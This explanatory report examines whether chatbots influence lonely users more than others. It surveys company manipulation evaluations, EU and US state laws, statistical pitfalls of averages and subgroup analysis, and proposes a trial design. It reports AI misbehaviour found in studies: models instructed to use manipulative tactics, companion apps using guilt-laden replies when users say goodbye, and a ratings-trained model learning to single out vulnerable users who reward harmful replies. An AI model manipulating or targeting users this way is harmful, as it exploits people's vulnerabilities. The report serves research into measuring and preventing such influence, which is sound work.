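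Testing whether different treatment leads to different influence would require real participants. Researchers could collect a model's replies to lonely users and to others, then randomly assign both lonely and less lonely people to read one kind or the other. If the replies written for lonely users influenced both groups more, the chatbot's behaviour would explain the difference. If lonely people were influenced more whichever replies they read, their susceptibility would explain it.

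## What company tests and laws ask about vulnerable users

AI companies test whether their models can manipulate people, and some also test how the models respond to users who seem emotionally dependent on them. Governments have begun to regulate the same behaviour. Most tests and laws don't single out lonely people. Companies mainly report results for users as a whole, while the laws give extra protection to groups such as children, or to people who show signs of suicide risk.

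### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind uses its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to decide when a model needs extra safeguards against severe harm. The framework includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company introduced in September 2025 and still calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably be expected to increase as a result, compared with a world without generative AI.

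The framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to manipulate people on a large scale. This description fits a fraudster or propagandist better than a companion chatbot that has learned to keep lonely people talking. The threshold also doesn't mention how vulnerable the people talking to the model are.

In April 2026, the company added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk of people losing control of AI. They don't cover manipulation, so a model's manipulation could do moderate harm to a fairly small group of lonely users without reaching any threshold in the framework.

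### What one manipulation test measures

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested one of its models against this threshold. The company recruited 610 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Some talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a particular position and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read flashcards that argued for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers recorded whether people were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

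The score is an odds ratio, which compares the chatbot with the flashcards:

odds ratio = (share who changed / share who did not, with the chatbot) / (share who changed / share who did not, with flashcards)

Suppose 30% of people change sides after talking with the chatbot and 20% do so after reading the flashcards. The odds of changing sides are 30/70, or about 0.43, for the chatbot and 20/80, or 0.25, for the flashcards. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, although people who used the chatbot were only 1.5 times as likely to change sides. A chatbot with an odds ratio of 1 could still influence people, because it would do as well as the flashcards, which can change people's minds too.

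*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company's researchers count a change of belief. Opinions run from 0 to 100, and people who start on the opposite side from the chatbot count as having changed their minds if they cross 50, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 5 to 45 does not. For people who start neutral or on the chatbot's side, the researchers count whether they move further in its direction.

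On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. But it was not significantly more effective than Google DeepMind's previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well short of the level that would prompt a closer investigation.

The report does not break these results down by loneliness or any other vulnerability, and the overall odds ratio can be the same whether or not the chatbot affects lonely people more. In the example above, suppose one participant in five is lonely and the flashcards change the minds of 20% of people, lonely or not. If the chatbot changes the minds of 50% of lonely people and 25% of the others, the overall figure is still 30% and the odds ratio is still 1.7, but the odds ratio for lonely people alone is 4. The test was also too small to study such differences well. If a fifth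 of its participants were lonely, only about 84 lonely people would have talked with the chatbot and 38 would have read the flashcards.

### Nine studies with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues extended the test in their larger project, in which participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read flashcards, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both chatbot groups but told it to use manipulative tactics in only one.

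Participants also made choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, they could give up part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to support a campaign group. In the investment studies, they could stake a bonus on the funds they had chosen. The organisations and funds were invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

The chatbot was most effective on investments and least effective on health. For investments, both versions changed more people's beliefs than the flashcards did and made people more willing to stake their bonus. On policy, both versions shifted beliefs more than the flashcards did, but neither significantly increased donations. On health, the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the flashcards to strengthen people's existing preferences. The health flashcards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive,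 so the low score may be due as much to the flashcards as to the model.

The researchers also used another language model, which they had checked against human ratings, to count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear or guilt. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not, yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction. This is only a correlation, and a model may use guilt because someone is already resisting. But a company that counted only manipulative tactics could misjudge how much influence its model had.

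Tests with simulated users can also be misleading. The model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the two behave differently in conversation. A company that wanted to test its chatbot on simulated lonely people would first need to check that these simulated users behave like real lonely people.

The results differed by country on every measure and every subject, mostly because participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US. The company can therefore detect differences between groups, but it has not yet studied loneliness. Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable people to future research, along with conversations about mental health, companionship and romance, where a lonely person's wish for company seems most likely to matter.

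King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company is exploring how to ethically test discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, because users might be more susceptible to manipulation in them. Such tests would single out a sensitive subject rather than a vulnerable group, so if lonely and contented people both discussed their religion, the average would again combine their results. However, the company has published its materials, so other researchers could repeat the studies and add a loneliness questionnaire.

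Google DeepMind has continued to test for manipulation. Its October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on the subject, including a section on testing by outside groups.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several companies' models would argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost always refused on extreme topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. The test measured whether the models would try to persuade, not whether they would succeed, so it doesn't show who would be easiest to persuade.

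### OpenAI: from persuasion to emotional reliance

OpenAI's first framework for severe risks, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that list with three categories that don't include persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't qualify and said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as through its rules on political campaigning.

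Influence on lonely users would be especially hard to fit into these criteria. If a chatbot gradually becomes the only adviser someone listens to, the harm isn't immediate and may be reversible, but it may still be serious for that person.

Some critics objected to the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society needs to respond to persuasive AI, but that OpenAI is still responsible too. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or handle it through the company's existing policies.

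The old framework would also have done little to protect lonely people. Its highest risk level applied only to models that could "convince almost anyone" to act against their own interests. A model that could do this only to lonely people would not have reached that level, however much it harmed them.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. The company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so this would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate did not measure whether users were lonely.

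The test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which the user seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. An automated grader judged whether the model's replies followed OpenAI's guidelines, for example by supporting the user's relationships with other people. An updated version of GPT-5 passed 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

The improvement is large, but the score measures the model's replies, not their effect on people. A reply can encourage someone to call a friend and still leave them more attached to the chatbot, perhaps because the reply was kind. The test also starts from conversations that already show signs of reliance, so it can't show whether lonely people become reliant more easily than others, or whether a model treats a lonely user differently before those signs appear.

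Anthropic has also studied persuasion and vulnerable users without setting a threshold for either. In 2024, it published an experiment in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument written by a person or a Claude model. Its 2025 policy on severe risks set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but not for persuasion. That December, it published tests of how Claude responds to people at risk of suicide or self-harm and how readily it flatters users.

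### Loneliness under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. One of the bans, in Article 5, concerns vulnerable people. An AI system breaks it if:

- it exploits a vulnerability that someone has because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation
- it does so with the aim or the effect of materially distorting that person's behaviour
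- this causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5, published in February 2025, don't count loneliness as a specific social or economic situation. Such a situation can be temporary, as with unemployment or debt, but the Commission considers loneliness too general because anyone can feel lonely. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could decide otherwise.

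The ban may still protect a lonely person for another reason, such as age or disability. For example, it could cover an 80-year-old widow if a companion app exploited her failing memory to get her savings. It would probably not cover a lonely 40-year-old accountant who lost his savings to the same app, even if he trusted it because he was lonely.

Another ban in the same article might protect him, and the Commission suggests it could cover the exploitation of loneliness. It applies to everyone, but only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. A companion that pretends it will be in danger unless its user sends money might fall under this ban. One that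 is affectionate and gives bad advice might not, even if a lonely user is particularly inclined to follow the advice.

Company tests can't settle whether a model would break either rule. Akbulut and colleagues point out that causing people significant harm in an experiment would be unethical, so researchers have to measure milder outcomes, such as whether people give up part of a bonus.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers manipulation before a model is released. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess a risk that it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier.

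The code mainly addresses attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It would clearly be relevant to a campaign that used chatbots to befriend millions of lonely voters, but less clearly to a companion app that isolated a few thousand of its users.

### Companion chatbot laws in New York and California

New York and California have passed laws on AI companions. New York's covers systems that simulate a continuing human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and talking about personal matters. California's law, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Both laws define a companion by what the chatbot does, regardless of who uses it.

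| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Suicide and self-harm | The company must make reasonable efforts to detect signs of either and refer users to crisis services | The company must have a protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services, and must publish details of it |
| Telling adults that the chatbot isn't human | At the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and every three hours if it continues | Only if a reasonable person might think that it was human |
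| Extra rules for minors | None | If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

The extra rules for minors are based on age, so a 16-year-old with many friends gets reminders to take a break, while a very lonely adult in California does not. Age is a crude measure of vulnerability, but a company can apply it without working out how its users feel. To protect lonely people in the same way, the company would have to ask users whether they are lonely or infer it from their conversations, and it could then use that information to exploit them.

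The rules on suicide and self-harm depend instead on a user's psychological state, whatever their age. But they apply only when the user shows signs of being at risk, which most lonely people never do. Someone who talks to a companion for five hours every night and mentions only that she has no friends would not trigger either state's rules.

An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill, so the law has no specific rule against the manipulative replies to goodbyes that researchers found in several companion apps.

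Reminders that a chatbot isn't human could help someone who has been misled into thinking it is. They are less likely to protect people from influence, since in Cheng and colleagues' experiments flattering advice swayed people just as much when they thought it came from an AI. The survey of Chinese students suggests that many lonely users already know they aren't talking to a person. If most do, they would learn nothing new from a reminder every three hours.

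## Should influence assessments report results separately for vulnerable users?

A stratified assessment reports results for defined groups of users as well as the overall average. The extra work is worthwhile only if harm may fall mainly on a small group, averages can hide this, researchers can tell who belongs to the group, and separate results would change what a company or regulator does.

### How an average can mislead

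Suppose a conversation with a chatbot moves 5% of users by 20 points and everyone else by 2. The average effect is:

0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9 points

A company that investigates only models with an average effect above 5 points would not investigate this model, even though it moves one user in 20 by 20 points.

How much separate reporting matters depends on the harm. For a campaign to shift public opinion, the total shift matters, and the average measures it well. But harm to an individual may begin only when the influence is large. For example, a 2-point shift might make someone slightly keener on a food supplement, while a 20-point shift might lead them to stop taking their prescribed medicine. If 5% of users shift by 20 points and the rest by 2, nearly all the harm falls on that 5%.

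An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a 2002 study by Robert Kraut and colleagues in which internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, but worse outcomes for introverts and people with little support. Kraut's team called this a "rich-get-richer" pattern.

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan apply the same idea to chatbots in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in September 2026. As SmarterArticles describes their argument, people with strong families and friendships tend to add an AI companion to the relationships they already have, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation. Lonely or isolated people are more likely to use an AI companion instead of human company. Over time they may get less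 practice dealing with people, which makes human company harder to find.

The paper builds a framework from earlier evidence and doesn't report a new trial, so it doesn't establish that companions cause this divergence. Some of that evidence comes from the survey of Character.AI users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that well-being was lower among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions, but this may be because unhappy people seek more support. The framework also concerns well-being and social skills, not how much a chatbot changes people's minds. It is relevant to influence mainly because isolated people may hear few opinions besides the chatbot's.

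Even when a chatbot influences two people equally, the consequences may differ. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested the advice that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about health and money. People who had worked in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once as advice for a generic user and once as advice for a particular client.

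The safety rating of the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, but stayed the same or rose for clients of low vulnerability. The models gave somewhat safer answers when the question included up to five facts about the client, but a gap of about one point remained for the most vulnerable clients.

Kempermann and colleagues strongly recommend that future evaluations consider separating users by vulnerability. Their own evidence is preliminary, because they did not check the model's ratings against human experts' ratings and used only three clients for each level of vulnerability in each topic. The clients' problems also combined poverty and illness with isolation, so the results don't show the effect of loneliness alone. The researchers class manipulation as a risk to all users, unlike the personal risks they studied. But the two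 kinds of risk can combine. If a chatbot talks two people into the same risky investment, the one already in debt has more to lose.

### Counting users or counting conversations

Suppose that 20% of users are lonely and have 20 conversations a month, while everyone else has 5. Among 100 users, the 20 lonely ones have 400 conversations a month in total, and so do the other 80. Lonely users would therefore make up 50% of an average over conversations, but only 20% of an average over users.

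| Shift per conversation | Average by user | Average by conversation | Monthly total for a lonely user | Monthly total for another user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely people 4, others 2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 80 | 10 |
| Everyone 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 60 | 15 |
| Lonely people 2, others 4 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 40 | 20 |

The average by conversation is 3 in every row, so it is the same whether a chatbot moves lonely people twice as far as others or half as far. The average by user changes, but it is lowest when lonely people are easiest to move. The monthly totals, which don't account for fading or saturation, are higher for lonely users in every row.

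The fourfold difference in use is much larger than surveys suggest for lonely people in general, though it may fit a minority of heavy users. With a smaller difference, the two averages would be closer together. An assessment could avoid the problem by reporting, for each group, the effect of one conversation and the number of conversations.

### Whether loneliness identifies the right people

The most direct objection to reporting results separately for lonely users is that loneliness may be the wrong characteristic to group by. In the South Korean experiment, lonelier people conformed less to AI opinions, and in the Replika trial, the more vulnerable participants did not report larger effects on their social lives. A company that gave lonely users extra protection because of the popular claim that they are easier to influence might be protecting the wrong people.

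This is a good reason not to assume we know whether lonely people are easier to influence, but measuring loneliness could still be useful. If a large trial found that lonely people were no easier to influence than others, companies could stop treating loneliness as a sign of susceptibility and look for other signs.

A weak marker of susceptibility causes a more serious problem because it can hide a large effect on a small group. In the earlier example, a chatbot moves 5% of users by 20 points and the rest by 2, and 20% of users are lonely. If all the highly susceptible people are lonely, the average effect is 6.5 points for lonely users and 2 for others, which a good trial could detect. If highly susceptible people are only twice as common among lonely users, the averages are 3.5 and 2.75. Most trials would miss that difference, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had no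 large effect on anyone.

Other characteristics might work better:

| Characteristic | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to connect | Predicted seeing a mind in Replika when loneliness did not | Can change from day to day |
| Attachment anxiety | Usually lasts for years, and predicted anthropomorphism of gadgets better than loneliness did | Little evidence on whether it affects deference to AI |
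| Emotional dependence | Closest to the harm that companies want to prevent | Develops through use, so researchers can't measure it in new users |
| Heavy use | Companies already record it without asking personal questions | Includes people who use a chatbot all day for work |

Gambling research suggests that heavy spending is a poor guide to who has a gambling problem. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a review, describes a Finnish survey in which the 4.2% of gamblers who spent most accounted for half of all spending. This group included 46% of the people with a gambling problem, so protecting only the biggest spenders would have missed more than half of the problem gamblers. It would also have included many people without a problem, since only 29% of the group had one. Heavy chatbot use could be an even poorer guide to who is at risk, since it may cost the user nothing.

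Loneliness and the desire to connect can also change during a study, sometimes because of the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano found no difference in desire to connect between the Replika and word-game groups on day 1. The Replika group scored higher on day 7 (1.95 compared with 1.46 out of 5) and on day 14, but there was no significant difference by day 21. Sorting people by their day 7 scores would have mixed those who came to Replika wanting company with those whose wish for company grew while they used the chatbot.

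Researchers should therefore measure these characteristics before anyone talks with the chatbot. A baseline loneliness score should remain useful for a few weeks, since in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI assistants changed loneliness by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A year-old score is a much poorer guide to how lonely someone feels now.

### False alarms

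Separate results also create more opportunities for chance findings. If researchers test eight unrelated characteristics that make no difference, each at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result is:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

The problem is common in cancer research. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) examined 379 large trials that reported results for subgroups of patients. The typical trial looked at eight characteristics, such as age or stage of disease. Only one trial corrected for the number of tests, and only 17% reported testing whether the treatment effect differed between subgroups.

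Researchers claimed to have found 101 such differences across 55 of these trials. Sherry and colleagues rated none of the claims as highly credible and only seven as moderately credible. Trials that had failed to meet their main goal tended to include more subgroup tests, perhaps because their researchers were looking for something positive to report. One stomach cancer trial suggested that adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy might help patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. A second trial in those patients found no benefit.

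If an AI company's model had a worryingly large average effect, the company could have an incentive to search for a group in which the effect was small and emphasise that result. Independent researchers might instead search for an alarming result.

The solution is to keep the analysis but restrict it. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* describes how to use ICEMAN, the tool Sherry and colleagues used to judge the claims, to check whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supported it, and whether an interaction test makes chance an unlikely explanation. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* also recommends checking that researchers planned the analysis before they saw the data and kept the number of groups small.

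By these standards, a finding that AI influences lonely people more would be less credible at first because the earlier evidence is mixed. Before anyone relied on it, researchers would need to have predicted it before the study and probably confirmed it in a second trial. They could also avoid dividing people at an arbitrary loneliness score, because choosing the cutoff gives them another chance to pick the most striking result.

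### Privacy, stigma and targeting

Asking people how often they have nobody to talk to is intrusive and will upset some of them. Inferring the answer without asking may be worse. A man who has never told anyone that he is lonely might reveal it by the hours he chats. Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, points out that traditional privacy rules centre on collecting data, and argues that chatbots require rules about what companies infer.

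Researchers can run a stratified trial without the company labeling or scoring every user of its product. They can ask consenting volunteers about loneliness and publish results only for groups.

Group results can still encourage a stereotype of lonely people as gullible. Suppose a chatbot moves lonely people 4 points further than others on average, and the changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of 15 points. A randomly chosen lonely person would move further than a randomly chosen other person only about 57% of the time. Researchers could report this figure next to the average difference to show how much the groups overlap.

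The same overlap makes special treatment hard to justify. A company that restricted what lonely adults could discuss with a chatbot would limit many people who were in no particular danger, and they might reasonably find this insulting. But separate results can still help a company decide which chatbot behaviours to change for everyone. If appeals to guilt when users say goodbye turn out to affect lonely people most, the company can remove those appeals for all users without labelling anyone as lonely.

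The most troubling objection to separate reporting is that a good measure of susceptibility would also help someone who wanted to exploit it. Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, warns that companions may turn emotional vulnerability into "a profitable behavioral category". The argument is that companies earn more when people use their products for longer, so their most valuable customers may be those who form intense attachments to a chatbot or rely on it too much. These customers could include children, grieving people and socially isolated people.

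A model can learn to target vulnerable users even if nobody measures vulnerability. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model trained on users' ratings learned to single out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful replies, although nobody had built a test to find them. The effect showed little sign of weakening when the researchers made the group smaller. A company that never looks at results for vulnerable users separately might therefore exploit them without knowing it.

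Publishing the size of a difference between groups would give a fraudster little help, but publishing a list of the messages that work best on lonely people, or software that detects loneliness from a few sentences, could help a great deal. An outside research group could hold the individual scores, publish the group results, and forbid the company to use the scores for training or advertising.

### Alternatives to splitting the results

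Oversampling lonely people, or recruiting more of them than a representative sample would contain, makes their separate results more precise. In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, Fang suggests a follow-up to the 28-day ChatGPT trial with participants who have severe loneliness or depression, and a control group that doesn't use AI.

Gambling researchers have used the same method. In *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, Forrest and McHale (2024) asked each of seven British operators for 20,000 accounts, including 7,000 from the relatively few customers who gambled on at least 100 days a year. They then gave these frequent gamblers' accounts less weight so that the totals described all customers. In an influence trial where half the participants are lonely but only 20% of users are, each lonely participant would have a weight of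 0.4 and each other participant a weight of 1.6. If the effect were 6.5 points for lonely participants and 2 points for the others, the unweighted average would be 4.25 points and the weighted average 2.9.

Assessments could also report the largest effects without deciding in advance who will experience them. Forrest and McHale found that the 1% of customers who staked most provided 37% of the operators' revenue and the top 5% provided two thirds, while the bottom half provided about 0.5%. In *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues (2024) measured the concentration of gambling losses in Norway in three ways: the mean divided by the median, the share of the top 1%, 5% or 10%, and the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone loses the same amount and approaches 1 when one person accounts for nearly all the losses.

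In the example of the 5% who move 20 points, the mean is 1.45 times the median, and the top 5% account for 34% of the total shift. But measures of concentration can mislead on their own. Some researchers have proposed that gambling operators should have to report a Gini coefficient, but Forrest and McHale point out that the coefficient would be 0 whether every customer spent £2 a week or every customer spent £200. A chatbot that moved everyone by 20 points would also score 0, so an assessment would have to report the size of the effect too.

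A gambling operator knows exactly how much each customer lost, but nobody can observe how much a chatbot changed a particular person's mind, because people's answers vary even without a chatbot. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 15 points. About 9% of people in a control group would then move more than 20 points in the chatbot's direction without talking to it. In the example, about 13.4% of chatbot users would do so. If the chatbot instead moved everyone by exactly 2.9 points, the figure would be 12.7%. Telling these two chatbots apart would take tens of thousands of participants, so reporting the upper tail works much better for hours of use, which companies can record, than for changes of opinion.

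Simulated users cost less than real ones and put nobody at risk. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, depression and insecure attachment. Each user also had one of six aims, such as relying on the chatbot emotionally or getting help with something risky. The researchers tested each of the 30 combinations in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model scored the chatbots' replies.

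The chatbots behaved worse with vulnerable users than with psychologically healthy simulated users, and their behaviour tended to worsen as conversations went on. Scores for insecurely attached users were in the middle of the range. The scores correlated moderately with clinicians' scores (0.49), slightly more than the clinicians' scores correlated with each other (0.41).

These tests had no human participants, so they can't measure influence. The simulated users also had instructions to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Loneliness was not one of the five vulnerabilities, though Weilnhammer and colleagues could easily add it.

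Monitoring after release covers the long relationships that trials usually miss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The more vulnerable or reliant on the chatbot users seemed, the more common these signs were. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk of distortion, evidence that it had actually happened was most strongly associated with users being attached to the chatbot and treating it as an authority.

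Monitoring shows only correlations, and it misses vulnerable users who don't mention their problems. It also has no control group, so it can't show what users would have believed without the chatbot. It is most useful for identifying which users and behaviours to study in a trial. Kempermann and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act could give approved researchers access to data for this purpose if it came to apply to services such as ChatGPT.

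### A workable trial

One practical design would start by giving a large panel of adults the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale and questions on desire to connect, attachment anxiety and low mood. The researchers would then recruit about 4,700 people, half from the loneliest fifth of the panel and half from the rest. If 15% dropped out, as in the Replika trial, about 4,000 would finish.

All participants would talk with the same chatbot for ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, on personal subjects they choose. In the final week, the researchers would randomly assign half of the lonely participants and half of the others to a conversation in which the chatbot argued for an unfamiliar, low-stakes proposal, such as a change to library opening hours. The remaining participants would discuss something unrelated. Because everyone would have used the chatbot for the same length of time, any difference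 in persuasion between lonely participants and the others should reflect susceptibility rather than exposure.

The main outcome would be support for the proposal from 0 to 100, measured before the conversation, straight after it and four weeks later. The researchers would preregister one main test, the interaction between the persuasive conversation and the baseline loneliness score:

support afterwards = b0 + b1·T + b2·L + b3·(T×L) + b4·support before

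The test should allow b3 to be negative or positive, given the South Korean experiment. A second test would do the same for desire to connect, with a correction for running two tests. A further analysis would add an interaction between T and low mood.

With an unexplained standard deviation of 15 points, this trial could reliably detect a difference of about 2.7 points between the lonely half and the rest. If the estimated difference were zero, it would rule out differences larger than about 1.9 points in either direction.

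The trial should also measure behaviour, for example by letting people give part of a bonus to a group that supports the proposal. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues found that on health and public policy, participants in India strengthened their beliefs less than participants in other countries but were more willing to act. The behavioural test would be less precise. If about 30% of people gave something, the trial could reliably detect only gaps of around 8 percentage points or more between lonely people and others.

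After the four weeks, participants could keep using the chatbot for another month while the researchers counted their conversations. This would show whether lonely people chose to use it more, which the researchers could report separately from the effect of each conversation.

A trial that recruits lonely people and gives them a chatbot to confide in needs stronger safeguards than an ordinary survey:

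- An independent board should compare participants' loneliness and distress every week with those of a smaller group who have no study chatbot, and stop the trial if the chatbot users are doing clearly worse.
- Participants should know from the start when their access will end, because distress at losing a chatbot can grow over several weeks.
- Nobody should learn from an invitation that the researchers have classed them as lonely.
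- The researchers should explain the persuasive conversation afterwards and correct any misleading claims. In the manipulation studies by Akbulut and colleagues, participants watched a video about the purpose of the research and had to pass a quiz on it.
- People at current risk of suicide should receive help instead of a place in the trial. The results would then not apply to them, so companies would still need separate tests of how their chatbots respond in a crisis.

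At the Replika trial's base pay of $110 a person, paying 4,000 participants would cost about $440,000. A company could justify that cost only if it was prepared to act on the result, so it should state its plans before the trial begins. It might decide to change the chatbot for all users and repeat the test if the difference is 3 points or more. If the trial ruled out a difference that large, the company could stop separating its results by loneliness and focus on heavy users instead.
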